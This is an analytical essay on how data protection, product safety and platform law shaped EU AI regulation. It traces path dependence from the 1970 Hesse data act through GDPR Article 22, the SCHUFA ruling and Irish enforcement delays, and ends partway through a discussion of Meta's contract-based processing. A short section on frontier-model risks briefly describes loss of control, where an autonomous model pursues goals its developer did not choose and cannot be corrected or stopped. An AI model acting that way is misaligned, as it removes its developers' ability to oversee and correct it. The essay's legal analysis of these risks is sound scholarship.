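# How data protection law, privacy statutes and platform rules shaped AI regulation

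## What path dependence means, and the three kinds of law behind AI rules

Most law on artificial intelligence is recent. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on the subject, entered into force in August 2024, and several US states, China and South Korea have adopted rules of their own. The legislators and officials who wrote these rules already had laws on personal data, product safety and online platforms, and agencies that knew how to administer them. Much of what they wrote for AI resembles those older laws, including their vocabulary and, in places, their gaps.

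Lawmakers may have modelled AI rules on older laws because that was easier than starting afresh, because the older approach suited the job, or because the EU's treaties allowed little else. Distinguishing these reasons matters most for the dangers of the most capable AI models, which hardly anyone had in mind when legislators wrote the older laws. The most helpful theory here is path dependence, which comes from economics and political science.

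### Path dependence, layering and drift

Over half of the world's railway routes use track 4 feet 8½ inches wide. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces the width to the British engineer George Stephenson, who knew it from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it when he built the early modern railways. Engineers since then have mostly preferred a broader track. But wheels have to fit the track, and railways almost never replace both at once. A new line also has to match its neighbours to exchange trains with them, so each mile of track built at the old width made any other width more expensive.

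*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) brought this idea from economics into political science. Pierson reserves the term "path dependence" for processes in which each step along a path makes it harder to leave, whereas many writers use it to mean only that earlier events affect later ones. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from a half to two thirds. The hundredth draw changes the proportions by less than one percentage point. Each urn therefore settles into a stable mix that nobody can predict beforehand and that the early draws largely determine. In law, path dependence is a process in which an early choice makes later alternatives harder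 to adopt, so the choice persists after its reasons have weakened.

Precedent makes it hard for courts to change course. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway looks at common-law systems such as the American one, where judges have to follow the earlier decisions of higher courts, so each ruling makes a similar one more likely. She also finds path dependence in the way new doctrine evolves from existing doctrine, and in the order in which many decision-makers choose between competing options. She concludes that courts should consider loosening the rule of precedent where its drawbacks are especially serious.

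Legislatures have no such rule. The EU could in principle have written its AI law from scratch, so something else must make it hard to depart from earlier law. Pierson's account of institutions suggests an explanation: people acquire skills, build organisations and form working relationships around a law. A regulator trains staff, companies set up compliance departments, and lawyers learn the concepts. A new law that reuses the old arrangement can rely on all of this instead of building it again. Hathaway's point about sequence also applies, since amendments have to compete with an existing draft.

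The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have challenged this whole line of argument. On their view, which Puffert summarises, people who can foresee a better option and coordinate on it will profit from switching, so a bad outcome survives only where fixing it would cost more than it gains. They disputed the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, citing studies that give the rival Dvorak layout an advantage of two to six per cent at most. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for one, and that a politician who faces voters in two years bears the burden of switching while someone else gets the benefit. His reply seems largely right for legislation. Part of the objection still holds, though, because showing that a rule was inherited does not settle whether it works.

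Path-dependent institutions still change. Mahoney and Thelen (2012), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish several ways this happens without a dramatic break. *Layering* means adding new rules on top of old ones without replacing them. *Drift* means that a rule stays the same but its effect changes because the world it governs changes. Japan's ruling party, for instance, left electoral districts alone while voters moved to the cities, so rural votes came to count for more. Where many actors can block reform, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering if the existing rules leave officials little discretion and drift if the rules leave them a lot.

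The EU is a natural place to look for both, because a new law needs the agreement of the Parliament and of the member states' governments. The AI Act contains a likely example of layering. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe a law with product safety at its core, to which negotiators later added provisions that depart from that design. Those provisions cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many systems.

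### Data protection, product safety and platform law

Data protection law governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about identifiable people. Its main text in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. The GDPR gives individuals rights over their data, and independent national data protection authorities enforce it. It replaced a 1995 directive. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws within certain limits, while a regulation binds people and companies directly. Kaminski and Selbst attribute the change to how far the national laws had diverged. Someone who thinks a company has misused her data can complain to her national authority and, if she is dissatisfied with the result, take the authority to court. American privacy statutes address some of the same issues, sector by sector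 and state by state.

The EU's product safety framework, officially the New Legislative Framework, covers goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. Before selling a product, the maker must show through a conformity assessment that it meets essential requirements, which the law states in general terms. Most of the detail is in technical standards, which private bodies write under EU law. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee on standards for the AI Act. Once a product is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can check it and order its withdrawal. As Kaminski and Selbst point out, these institutions look at how products behave on the market and do not hear cases about fundamental rights. The AI Act draws openly on this framework. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) described the Commission's draft as adapting conformity assessment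 from product safety law, and *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) finds that the Act kept this basis through the negotiations.

Platform law deals with companies that host, rank and recommend what other people post or sell. In the EU it began with the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, and its centre is now the Digital Services Act of 2022. That act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks at the scale of society, and the European Commission itself supervises how they do this. The act was still a draft when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* lists it alongside a draft Digital Markets Act, a new regulation on machinery, a planned revision of product liability and a draft law on data sharing. Because these bills were in preparation at the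 same time, their drafters could borrow ideas from one another as well as from older laws.

### How to tell whether a rule was inherited

Rixen and Viola, in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, complain that scholars use the term for many different things, often just for the vague idea that history matters. A claim about AI law can fail in the same way if it only points to an older rule that resembles the new one.

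A better test first requires that lawmakers could really have chosen another rule, such as a rejected amendment or a design from an earlier draft or another country's statute. Second, the earlier law must have made that alternative harder to adopt in a way one can describe, for example because the chosen rule could rely on an agency with trained staff while the alternative needed an agency that did not yet exist. Third, rival explanations must explain the outcome less well. Pierson writes that "we have to go back and look" rather than assume that an institution exists because it is useful.

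The most common alternative explanation to path dependence is that similar problems lead regulators to choose similar tools. Product safety law and the AI Act both require technical documentation, but this is weak evidence of path dependence because any regulator of a complicated technology would want documentation. The AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark found on toys and toasters. Nothing about software makes a CE mark an obvious choice, so a shared detail like this is much stronger evidence than a general resemblance. Comparisons with countries that never had the earlier law are also much more informative, provided those countries did not copy the EU.

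Treaty powers are a more serious rival explanation in Europe than Americans may expect. The EU has only the powers that its member states have conferred on it. It shares power over the internal market with them, can only support them on industry and culture, and leaves internal security largely to them. Kaminski and Selbst note that the whole product safety regime rests on the internal market power, as does much of the AI Act. That shared basis doesn't show that the treaties dictated a product law, because the Digital Services Act rests on the same power and works quite differently. The treaties narrow the EU's options a good deal but rarely leave only one.

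Lobbying and bargaining can also produce a rule that looks inherited from earlier law. In *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Haziyev (2025) attributes the Act's tiered structure to disputes between France, which wanted to cultivate European AI companies, and Germany, which leaned towards cautious risk management. The thesis relies on legislative texts, national strategies and public statements, so it cannot show what companies told ministers in private. Earlier laws also create lobbies, so lobbying can itself be a result of path dependence, as when a certification body presses for conformity assessment because it already earns its living from it. Resistance from a start-up that would oppose any regulation is a separate cause.

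Timing is the hardest explanation to separate from path dependence, because path dependence is itself a theory about the order of events. The Commission published its AI proposal in April 2021, some nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal lacked rules for general-purpose AI models at least partly because few people outside the field were thinking about such models, and lawmakers with no earlier statutes to build on would probably have left the same gap. The later attempt to fill it is better evidence. If lawmakers could easily add a suitable rule, timing explains the gap. If the existing design made the addition awkward or difficult, path dependence may be part of the explanation.

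### How the EU makes a law, and what drafts can prove

Most EU laws pass through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council of the EU, which consists of national ministers, then each work out a position. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2021) explains that the two must agree on an identical text. The treaty provides for up to three readings, but according to the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85 per cent of laws pass at the first, because negotiators from the three institutions settle the text informally in meetings known as *trilogues*. The AI Act also took this route, with a proposal in 2021, trilogues in 2023 and adoption in 2024.

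The finished law has articles, which are binding, and often annexes, which are also binding but easier to update. The *recitals*, numbered paragraphs that state the law's purposes, come before the articles. Recitals create no duties of their own, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets articles in light of their purpose, so a recital can determine what an article means. Recitals also help historians because they often name the older laws that the drafters had in mind, but they give only the official reasons for the law, and there may be others.

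Trilogue negotiators work from a four-column table. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2018), the first three columns contain the Commission's proposal and the institutions' positions, and the fourth records compromises that the negotiators have reached or suggested. Parliament refused to give the fourth column to a citizen, Emilio De Capitani, who went to court. The General Court of the European Union (2018) sided with him in *The European Parliament must in principle grant access, on specific request* and described trilogues as a decisive stage of law-making.

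The side-by-side columns show which institution introduced a phrase, when, and what it replaced. That answers the part of the test about alternatives, since a provision that Parliament proposed and the final text lacks was plainly available. The columns are much weaker evidence of cost or motive. *AI Safety* (2024), an opinion paper, goes too far in inferring motive. It argues that "safety" in early versions of the AI Act meant the health and safety of people, as in the "safety component" of a machine, and that by December 2023 the AI safety movement had influenced a shift in the word's meaning towards the safety of AI itself. Its evidence for the later wording is a Parliament press release on the political deal. A press release is poor evidence of the wording of the articles, and even a real change in the articles would not show who caused it.

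Drafts also don't show options that nobody put forward. Pierson notes that power is often least visible where it is most unequal, because the weaker side expects to lose and does not try. The political scientist Capoccia lists control over the timing of reform as one way incumbents delay or prevent change. In the EU, the Commission has a good deal of that control through its right to propose legislation. If the tables show no argument over a provision, everyone may have been content with it, or its opponents may have given up. Consultation replies and regulators' opinions from before the proposal help to establish which.

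### Risks from frontier models

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The risks particular to these models differ from the harms that the older laws mostly address, such as an unfair refusal of credit or a faulty machine, which usually have an identifiable victim and a remedy afterwards.

One risk is that a model gives substantial help to someone who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. The developer did not intend this use and may never learn of it. A second risk is loss of control, in which a model that acts on its own for long stretches may pursue goals its developer did not choose, and the developer may be unable to correct or stop it. Theft is a third risk because a model's abilities are stored in its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without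 the developer's safeguards, and no authority can order a thief to return every copy.

Harm can also occur before release. Developers use new models inside the company, to write code or do research, for weeks or months before customers get them, and some models never go on sale. This *internal deployment* can lead to loss of control or theft, as public release can, even when there is no product on the market and no outside user.

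The AI Act's nearest term is "systemic risk", which it applies to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". The legal term is broader in some respects because it includes large-scale damage to fundamental rights. The Digital Services Act uses the same term in a duty it places on the largest platforms.

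## 1970 to 2018: data protection law is built around the person and the decision

The first data protection law came from the West German state of Hesse, whose government wanted computers throughout its administration by 1980. A 1965 development plan relied on large-scale data collection to guide economic and social policy, and in 1969 the state parliament set up a central computing office and a network of municipal data centres. According to *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019), this led to worries that the executive might come to know far more than the parliament that was supposed to control it, and that citizens might lose their privacy altogether.

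The second worry had a practical basis. Officials in Hesse kept each citizen's name, address and date of birth in well over a hundred separate card indexes, according to the first annual report of the state's new data protection commissioner (Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter, *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht*, 1972). The duplication was wasteful, but it prevented any single office from seeing everything. An integrated computer system would remove both the waste and this protection.

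### Hesse: data, citizens and the balance of power

The Hesse act of 7 October 1970 covered all data that the state's public bodies stored for machine processing, whether or not the data concerned a person. Officials had to keep unauthorised people from reading, altering or destroying the data. Anyone could have wrong data about themselves corrected, and anyone who thought the computer processing had violated their rights could complain to the commissioner. The parliament elected the commissioner, and no minister could give the commissioner instructions.

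The act required this commissioner to monitor whether officials kept citizens' data confidential and whether computers were shifting power from parliament to government, or from the municipalities to the state. He could propose measures to counter such shifts. Members of parliament gained a right to query the state's databases for information that did not identify anyone.

He could report a breach to the responsible supervisory authority and suggest improvements, but he could not issue orders. His budget for 1971 and 1972 provided for one mid-ranking official and a typist. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), an advisory committee's report to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, recounts that he discovered a computer in a university clinic only because a newspaper reported a fire there. The committee thought the act did more for the integrity of the state's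 data and government than for the people of the state.

That judgement is fair to the text, but the second task was more unusual because it treated computing as something that could damage institutions even if nobody's file leaked. The Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter argued that the two dangers were linked, because an administration that can see into private lives also gains power relative to parliament. He also warned against waiting for the technology to mature before legislating. Once the state had paid for expensive systems and reorganised its work around them, he wrote, practical constraints would narrow the legislature's choices, and adding safeguards later might be very expensive or impossible. This is a path-dependence argument about machines rather than laws, made nearly thirty years before Pierson's article.

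The task of watching the balance of power did not spread. The commissioner's next report, Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter (1973), opens its chapter on the separation of powers with the heading "no new developments". Neither the EU's 1995 directive nor the GDPR gives regulators such a task. Part of the reason is probably constitutional. A German state had no power to regulate data processing by private companies, so the Hesse act could only cover government. The federal act of 1977 covered private companies as well as federal bodies, and a rule about parliament and government does little for a bank's customers.

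Hesse's second data protection act, of 1978, adopted *purpose limitation* from the federal act and tightened it, according to *Hessisches Datenschutz- und Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (Hessischer Beauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, 2023). Under purpose limitation, whoever collects data for one purpose may not freely use them for another.

In December 1983, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a national census and derived a right of "informational self-determination" from the constitutional protection of dignity and personality. Under this right, each person decides, in principle, who may process which data about them and for what purpose. The federation and every state had to revise their laws, and Hesse's third act, of 1986, made this right its stated aim. The person therefore became central to German data protection law through a constitutional requirement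 rather than legislative habit.

### Fair information practices, and the licence that lost

The American committee, led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, at first doubted that there was much of a problem. After hearing over a hundred witnesses, it concluded that computerised records could affect people much more easily than people could affect the records. It proposed a code of *fair information practice* with five principles. No record-keeping system should be secret. People should be able to find out what a record contains and how an organisation uses it. They should be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent. They should be able to correct mistakes. Organisations must ensure that data are reliable for the intended use and guard against misuse.

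Most privacy law derives from these principles, including the GDPR's rights of access and correction. The principles also contain an early version of the law's focus on decisions. The committee separated statistical systems from "administrative" ones, which are used to make decisions about an individual's qualifications, character, rights, opportunities or benefits, and it gave people the fullest rights over the administrative systems.

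Sweden chose licensing in the same year. Public opposition to its 1969 census had led to an official inquiry and then to the Data Act of 1973, which required a licence from a new Data Inspectorate to set up any automated system containing personal data. The American committee considered this model and called it the "strongest" mechanism anyone had suggested, but rejected it. It thought that computer systems were too numerous and varied for a single federal agency, and that licensing would be costly, might block useful applications and lacked public support. It preferred to let individuals sue, alone or in class actions. It also declined to say when an organisation should build a system at all, because it doubted that anyone could write workable criteria. In 1974 Congress legislated for federal agencies only, and American privacy law developed sector by sector.

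Licensing was therefore a real alternative, in force in Sweden until 1998, when the country brought its law into line with the EU directive. By then most office desks had computers, and the American objection about numbers had become much stronger. I would not call this path dependence, because licensing suited a world of few computers, and that is enough to explain its disappearance.

Purpose limitation is harder to trace to a single source. A British committee under Kenneth Younger recommended in 1972 that organisations treat information as held for a specific purpose, HEW's advisers in the United States proposed much the same in 1973, and the German federal act followed in 1977. Regulators facing the same problem might well have arrived at this rule separately, but these committees also read one another, and HEW's advisers reprinted the British list in an appendix, so it is unclear whether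 the rule was borrowed.

### From a French article to a European one

The rule on automated decisions has a much clearer origin. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a French government project to link official files through a single identification number, and the resulting scandal led to the data protection law of January 1978. The Sénat's printed text opens with the statement that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty.

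Article 2 turned this into a rule about decisions. No court could base a judgement of someone's behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and private companies could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for such a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

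When the Commission proposed a European directive in 1990, it included a right not to be subject to an administrative or private decision that assessed a person's conduct on the sole basis of an automated profile. This is too close to the French wording to be a coincidence, because few rules written out of a general wish to control computers would mention profile, personality and sole basis.

The Data Protection Directive of 1995 kept the idea in Article 15, which Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, calls a qualified right. It applied only to decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected the person, and that rested solely on automated processing evaluating personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. A company could make such decisions when entering into a contract if it granted the person's request or gave them a chance to put their view,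 and national law could authorise further cases. Some member states read the article as a ban, and others as a right that people had to invoke.

Article 15 was a small part of the directive, which rested on the EU's power over the internal market. The Commission wanted data to move freely between countries whose laws differed. In 1989, for example, the French authority had let Fiat's French subsidiary send staff records to Italy only after the company signed a contract protecting them. The directive set a common minimum of protection and common procedures. Organisations had to notify a national authority before they began automated processing, and the authority kept a public register. If the processing was likely to present specific risks, the authority had to examine it before it started, a procedure known as *prior checking*. Prior checking loosely followed the Swedish licence, but applied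 to a few cases instead of all of them.

The directive also required the national authorities to act with "complete independence". Germany had left the supervision of private companies under state ministries, and in March 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that this broke the rule. Hesse responded in 2011 by making its commissioner responsible for supervising private companies too, according to the Hessischer Beauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit.

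By the time the GDPR was drafted, the EU's highest law, as well as the 1995 directive, required data protection authorities to be independent. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, and no regulation can override it. The Charter's official explanations name the directive among the article's sources, so the rule that constrained the GDPR's drafters came partly from earlier ordinary legislation. The Charter did not require the authorities to be national.

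### Drafting the GDPR, 2012 to 2016

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. Members of the European Parliament tabled almost 4,000 amendments, and the Parliament adopted its position in March 2014. The Council agreed its own position in June 2015, and negotiators reached a deal that December. The Parliament and the Council adopted the law in April 2016. The rule on automated decisions was Article 20, "Measures based on profiling", in the proposal and became Article 22, "Automated individual decision-making, including profiling", in the final text.

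| Text | Degree of automation | What the person could learn |
|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 | Sole basis (for courts, any basis) | The information and reasoning behind the result |
| Directive, 1995 | Solely automated | The "logic involved" |
| Commission proposal, 2012 | Solely automated | That such processing takes place, and its expected effects |
| Parliament's position, 2014 | Solely *or predominantly* automated | An explanation of the decision, after a human assessment |
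| GDPR, 2016 | Solely automated | "Meaningful information about the logic involved"; an explanation of the decision appears only in a recital |

The Parliament's version would have covered a loan officer who nearly always follows the computer, and it would have put the explanation in a binding article. The final text did neither. The word "solely" had lasted from 1978 through a directive and a regulation, even though one of the two legislators had formally adopted an alternative. This meets the first part of the test for inheritance. The evidence for the second part is weaker. Existing law gave negotiators a familiar phrase, but banks and insurers also had an obvious interest in keeping the rule narrow, and the drafts don't show which mattered more.

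Article 22 did change in other ways. *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Mendoza and Bygrave, 2017) compares it with its predecessor in the directive. The new article allows automated decisions with a person's explicit consent, an exception the directive lacked. It also gives people who consented, or who are party to a contract, the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision.

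### From the register to the company's own assessment

The bigger change was the end of general registration. The Commission argued that notifying authorities cost companies €130 million a year and often did little to protect privacy. A regulator can learn very little about which systems are dangerous from a register that contains nearly every payroll in Europe.

*Accountability* took its place. Article 5(2) makes the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, responsible for complying with the law's principles and requires it to be able to show that it does. Article 24 requires it to take measures that suit the nature and purposes of the processing and the risks to people. Most organisations keep internal records and show them to the authority on request.

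Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. The controller describes the processing and its purposes, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and explains how it will address them. Regulators in Canada and Britain had already promoted voluntary assessments of this kind. Article 35 makes them compulsory for cases such as extensive automated evaluation of people on which significant decisions are based. Unlike Article 22, this rule is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank whose staff make the final decision may fall outside Article 22 but still have to carry out an assessment.

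The authority becomes involved only under Article 36. In the 2012 proposal, it could insist on consultation for types of processing that it considered risky. In the final version, the controller must consult it only if the assessment shows a high risk in the absence of mitigating measures, and regulators take this to mean a risk that remains high after the controller has done what it can. The authority then has eight weeks to advise, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can ban the processing. But a controller that judges its own safeguards sufficient need not consult the authority or publish the assessment. The proposal had also required controllers to seek the views of the people affected, but the final text requires this only "where appropriate".

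So the examination of risky systems moved from the authority to the company. Lawmakers could have kept the directive's prior checking, but they dropped it because it was slow and expensive, which again counts against the idea that old rules simply persisted. The company still examines what the authority did, the risks to natural persons from the processing of personal data.

Mei and Sag (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* that the GDPR and the AI Act use the language of fundamental rights as cover for tools that manage risk and keep institutions stable. Articles 24 and 35 of the GDPR fit that account quite well. The rest of the GDPR fits it less well, because individuals can demand their data, complain, and sue both the company and the authority. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, instead see the GDPR as translating constitutional principles into rules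 for a society run on algorithms. Both descriptions seem partly right, because individuals hold the rights while companies do most of the risk assessment.

### One lead authority and much larger fines

A company that operates in every member state could face more than two dozen authorities. Under the GDPR's *one-stop shop* (Article 56), the authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the lead authority's competence is not exclusive. The lead authority must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it does not accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board, which includes the heads of all the national authorities, issues a binding decision.

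The Commission had wanted a more centralised system. Its 2012 proposal gave sole competence over a company to the authority in the country of its main establishment, and allowed the Commission to suspend a national authority's draft measure. National authorities objected that the suspension power would compromise their independence, and the Council's legal service worried that people would have to challenge decisions in a foreign court. The compromise kept the lead authority, gave the other authorities a say and moved the final decision from the Commission to a board of regulators. The directive shaped this outcome because it had established the national authorities' independence, which put them in a position to defend that independence.

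The GDPR sharply raised the maximum fines for data protection breaches. Under the directive, each country set its own fines, and in January 2014 the French authority fined Google €150,000, the most it could then impose for a first offence. The GDPR allows up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of its basic principles or of people's rights. The ceiling is €10 million or 2 per cent for lesser breaches, including failure to carry out an impact assessment. The turnover-based cap came from EU competition law, which already limited fines to 10 per cent of turnover. Under a GDPR recital, authorities should also use competition law's concept of an undertaking, so that a subsidiary's fine can reflect the size of the whole group.

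### Article 22, one step at a time

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The bank buys a credit score from an agency, and its software rejects everyone who scores below a threshold. A lawyer would take the following steps to find out whether Article 22 protects her.

1. The article applies only to a decision about her. The rejection is one.
2. The decision must rest *solely* on automated processing, which includes profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal aspects. A clerk who clicks "confirm" does not change this. According to the regulators' joint guidelines, the human must have the authority and competence to change the result.
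3. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way. A recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
4. The bank may still decide this way if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented.
5. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, she can demand human intervention, state her view and contest the result. Data on matters such as health or ethnic origin may play a part only under stricter conditions.

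The weak point is that two companies are involved. The agency can say it decides nothing, and the bank can say it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. This is roughly what happened in the SCHUFA case. A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and the general method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. She complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, where SCHUFA is based, and went to court when he rejected her complaint.

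On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the scoring agency would escape Article 22 and the lender would not have the information the applicant needed. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it, and so settled an old disagreement between member states. In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of the cases in which automated decisions are allowed.

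In SCHUFA, a court extended old wording to a practice it had not been written for. The French legislators of 1978 pictured an official with a computer profile on the desk. By the 2010s one company was producing profiles for thousands of others, and the unchanged wording would have covered fewer and fewer of the decisions that mattered. The ruling provided some of the coverage that the Parliament had sought with the word "predominantly" and failed to get, but only where an upstream score largely determines the outcome. A lender whose staff really weigh the score against other evidence remains outside the article.

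### Is there a right to an explanation?

From 2016 onwards, scholars argued about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Those who denied the right pointed out that an "explanation of the decision" is mentioned only in Recital 71, which, unlike the articles, creates no duties, and that negotiators did not adopt the binding version Parliament had proposed. They read Articles 13 to 15 as entitling people only to a general description of how a system works, such as the kinds of data it uses. Their opponents answered that the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by those articles must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that nobody can contest a decision without knowing how the company reached it.

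The Court of Justice largely sided with the second group on 27 February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h), the right of access, gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. An agency that claims trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

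The Court relied on the purpose of the law, even though the drafting history had seemed to favour the sceptics. A rejected amendment is therefore poor evidence of how a court will interpret the final text.

### Harms outside the design

By 2018 the basic design was settled. The GDPR applies when someone processes personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person, and it protects the people the data are about. Article 5 requires controllers to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The purpose also determines, among other things, how much data a controller may collect and how long it may keep them.

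The GDPR's recitals list harms beyond privacy among the risks that controllers have to consider, including discrimination, financial loss, identity theft and physical damage. But the harm must arise from the processing of personal data, and the American HEW committee had already noticed in 1973 how much this excludes. In a footnote to its report, the committee mentioned computers that were starting to run power systems, factories and high-speed railways. These machines needed little or no information about identifiable people, so the committee put their social risks beyond the scope of its report. That limit was sensible for a study of record-keeping, and it became a gap only when people began to treat data protection law as the general law of computing.

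Harms to groups also fit awkwardly into data protection law. When police use software to predict which streets will see burglaries and send more patrols there, residents face more stops, although the software has made no prediction about any of them by name. Lynskey, in *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law*, finds it uncertain whether predictive policing falls under data protection law, even though the Court of Justice interprets personal data broadly. A separate directive covers police work, and national security falls outside EU data protection law.

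Article 22 is narrower still, since it applies only to decisions about a particular person. A system that disrupts a payment network or helps someone design a poison harms people without deciding anything about them. If it did so without processing personal data, the GDPR would not apply, however large the damage.

The purpose rule works best where an organisation knows in advance what its system is for, as the bank in the example does. The bank can write "assessing loan applications" in its records, and the regulator can check the data against that purpose. The rule works less well for software that can do thousands of things its maker never listed. Even if the maker has correctly stated its purposes for personal data, the GDPR does not require it to assess what other people could do with the software in tasks that involve no personal data.

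## 2018 to 2022: slow GDPR enforcement and central supervision of large platforms

Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Twitter had their European headquarters in Ireland when the GDPR began to apply, and TikTok joined them later. Under the one-stop shop, Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore became the lead authority for most of the companies that people in other countries wanted to complain about. A user in Vienna could still complain to the Austrian authority, but it would send the file to Dublin.

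### The Irish backlog, counted two ways

In September 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, published *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (Ryan and Toner, 2021), which used freedom of information requests to get figures from the system EU data protection authorities use to exchange cases. In May 2021 Ireland was the lead authority in 164 cross-border cases. In three years it had sent the other authorities four draft decisions, leaving 98 per cent of the cases undecided. Spain's authority, with a smaller budget, had sent 41 drafts and dealt with about half its cases.

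The count covers draft decisions because the rest of the procedure depends on them. Other authorities can object only once they have a draft, and the European Data Protection Board can settle a dispute only if someone has objected. Ryan and Toner concluded that no other regulator could intervene while Ireland asserted its lead role. That is slightly too strong, because the GDPR has an urgency procedure, though it is a poor substitute for ordinary enforcement. Norway used it in 2023 to ban Meta's targeted advertising on its own territory and then went to the Board, which ordered a ban across the European Economic Area (New Straits Times, 2023).

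Helen Dixon, who ran the Irish authority, called the 2 per cent figure "completely meaningless", according to The Irish Times' *Dixon defends data regulator from MEPs’ attack*. She said her office had handled 18,000 cases and resolved over 15,000, including more than 700 of about 1,300 cross-border ones. In March 2022 the Data Protection Commission (2022) published fuller statistics. It had received 969 valid cross-border complaints as lead authority and concluded 634 of them by the end of 2021. It had closed 544 of these by "amicable resolution", in which the regulator helps the company and the complainant to settle, 82 because the complainant had stopped pursuing the matter, and the remaining eight in other ways. The office had circulated nine draft decisions, including some from inquiries it had opened itself.

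Both sets of numbers can be right, since they count different things. One case may combine many complaints or begin without any, and a complaint may end without a decision. Irish law treats an amicably resolved complaint as withdrawn, so the regulator wrote no draft decision and the other authorities had nothing to object to. This is sensible when someone only wants a copy of her data, but it doesn't help other users if the company treats everyone the same way. Ryan (2022), in *DPC problems are not due to Irish legislation*, notes that 86 per cent of the complaints concerned just ten organisations, and that the Board's guidelines advise against settling where further violations are likely. The regulator's statistics show that its staff were busy, but they don't address the criticism that it rarely ruled on how the largest companies made their money.

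It is harder to say why Ireland was slow. A lack of money seems a weak explanation, at least by 2021, when the Irish authority's budget had risen to fifth among the EU's data protection authorities. Critics suspected that Ireland went easy on technology companies because it wanted to attract them, which Dixon rejected. The comparison with Spain is also a little unfair, because a dispute over Facebook's business model takes much more work than most disputes, and Facebook can afford to contest every step. Technical expertise was scarce nearly everywhere. Ryan and Toner found that only 9.7 per cent of the authorities' staff were technology specialists, and that more than half of the member states had four or fewer.

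### Meta's contract with its users

The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on one of six legal grounds. One is consent, which people can refuse, and another is that the processing is necessary for a contract. Shortly before May 2018, Meta changed the terms of service for Facebook and Instagram and began to rely on the contract ground. It argued that users who accepted the terms had made a contract for a personalised service, which included advertising based on their behaviour.

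On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook and a Belgian user complained about Instagram. The Irish draft decision came in October 2021. It found that Meta had not been open enough with its users but accepted the argument that its contract with them justified its data use, according to Irish Legal News' *Facebook and Instagram fined €390m over GDPR breaches*. Authorities from ten countries objected. One objection, which Zhou quotes, was that this reading "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument", since any company could write its data use into its terms.

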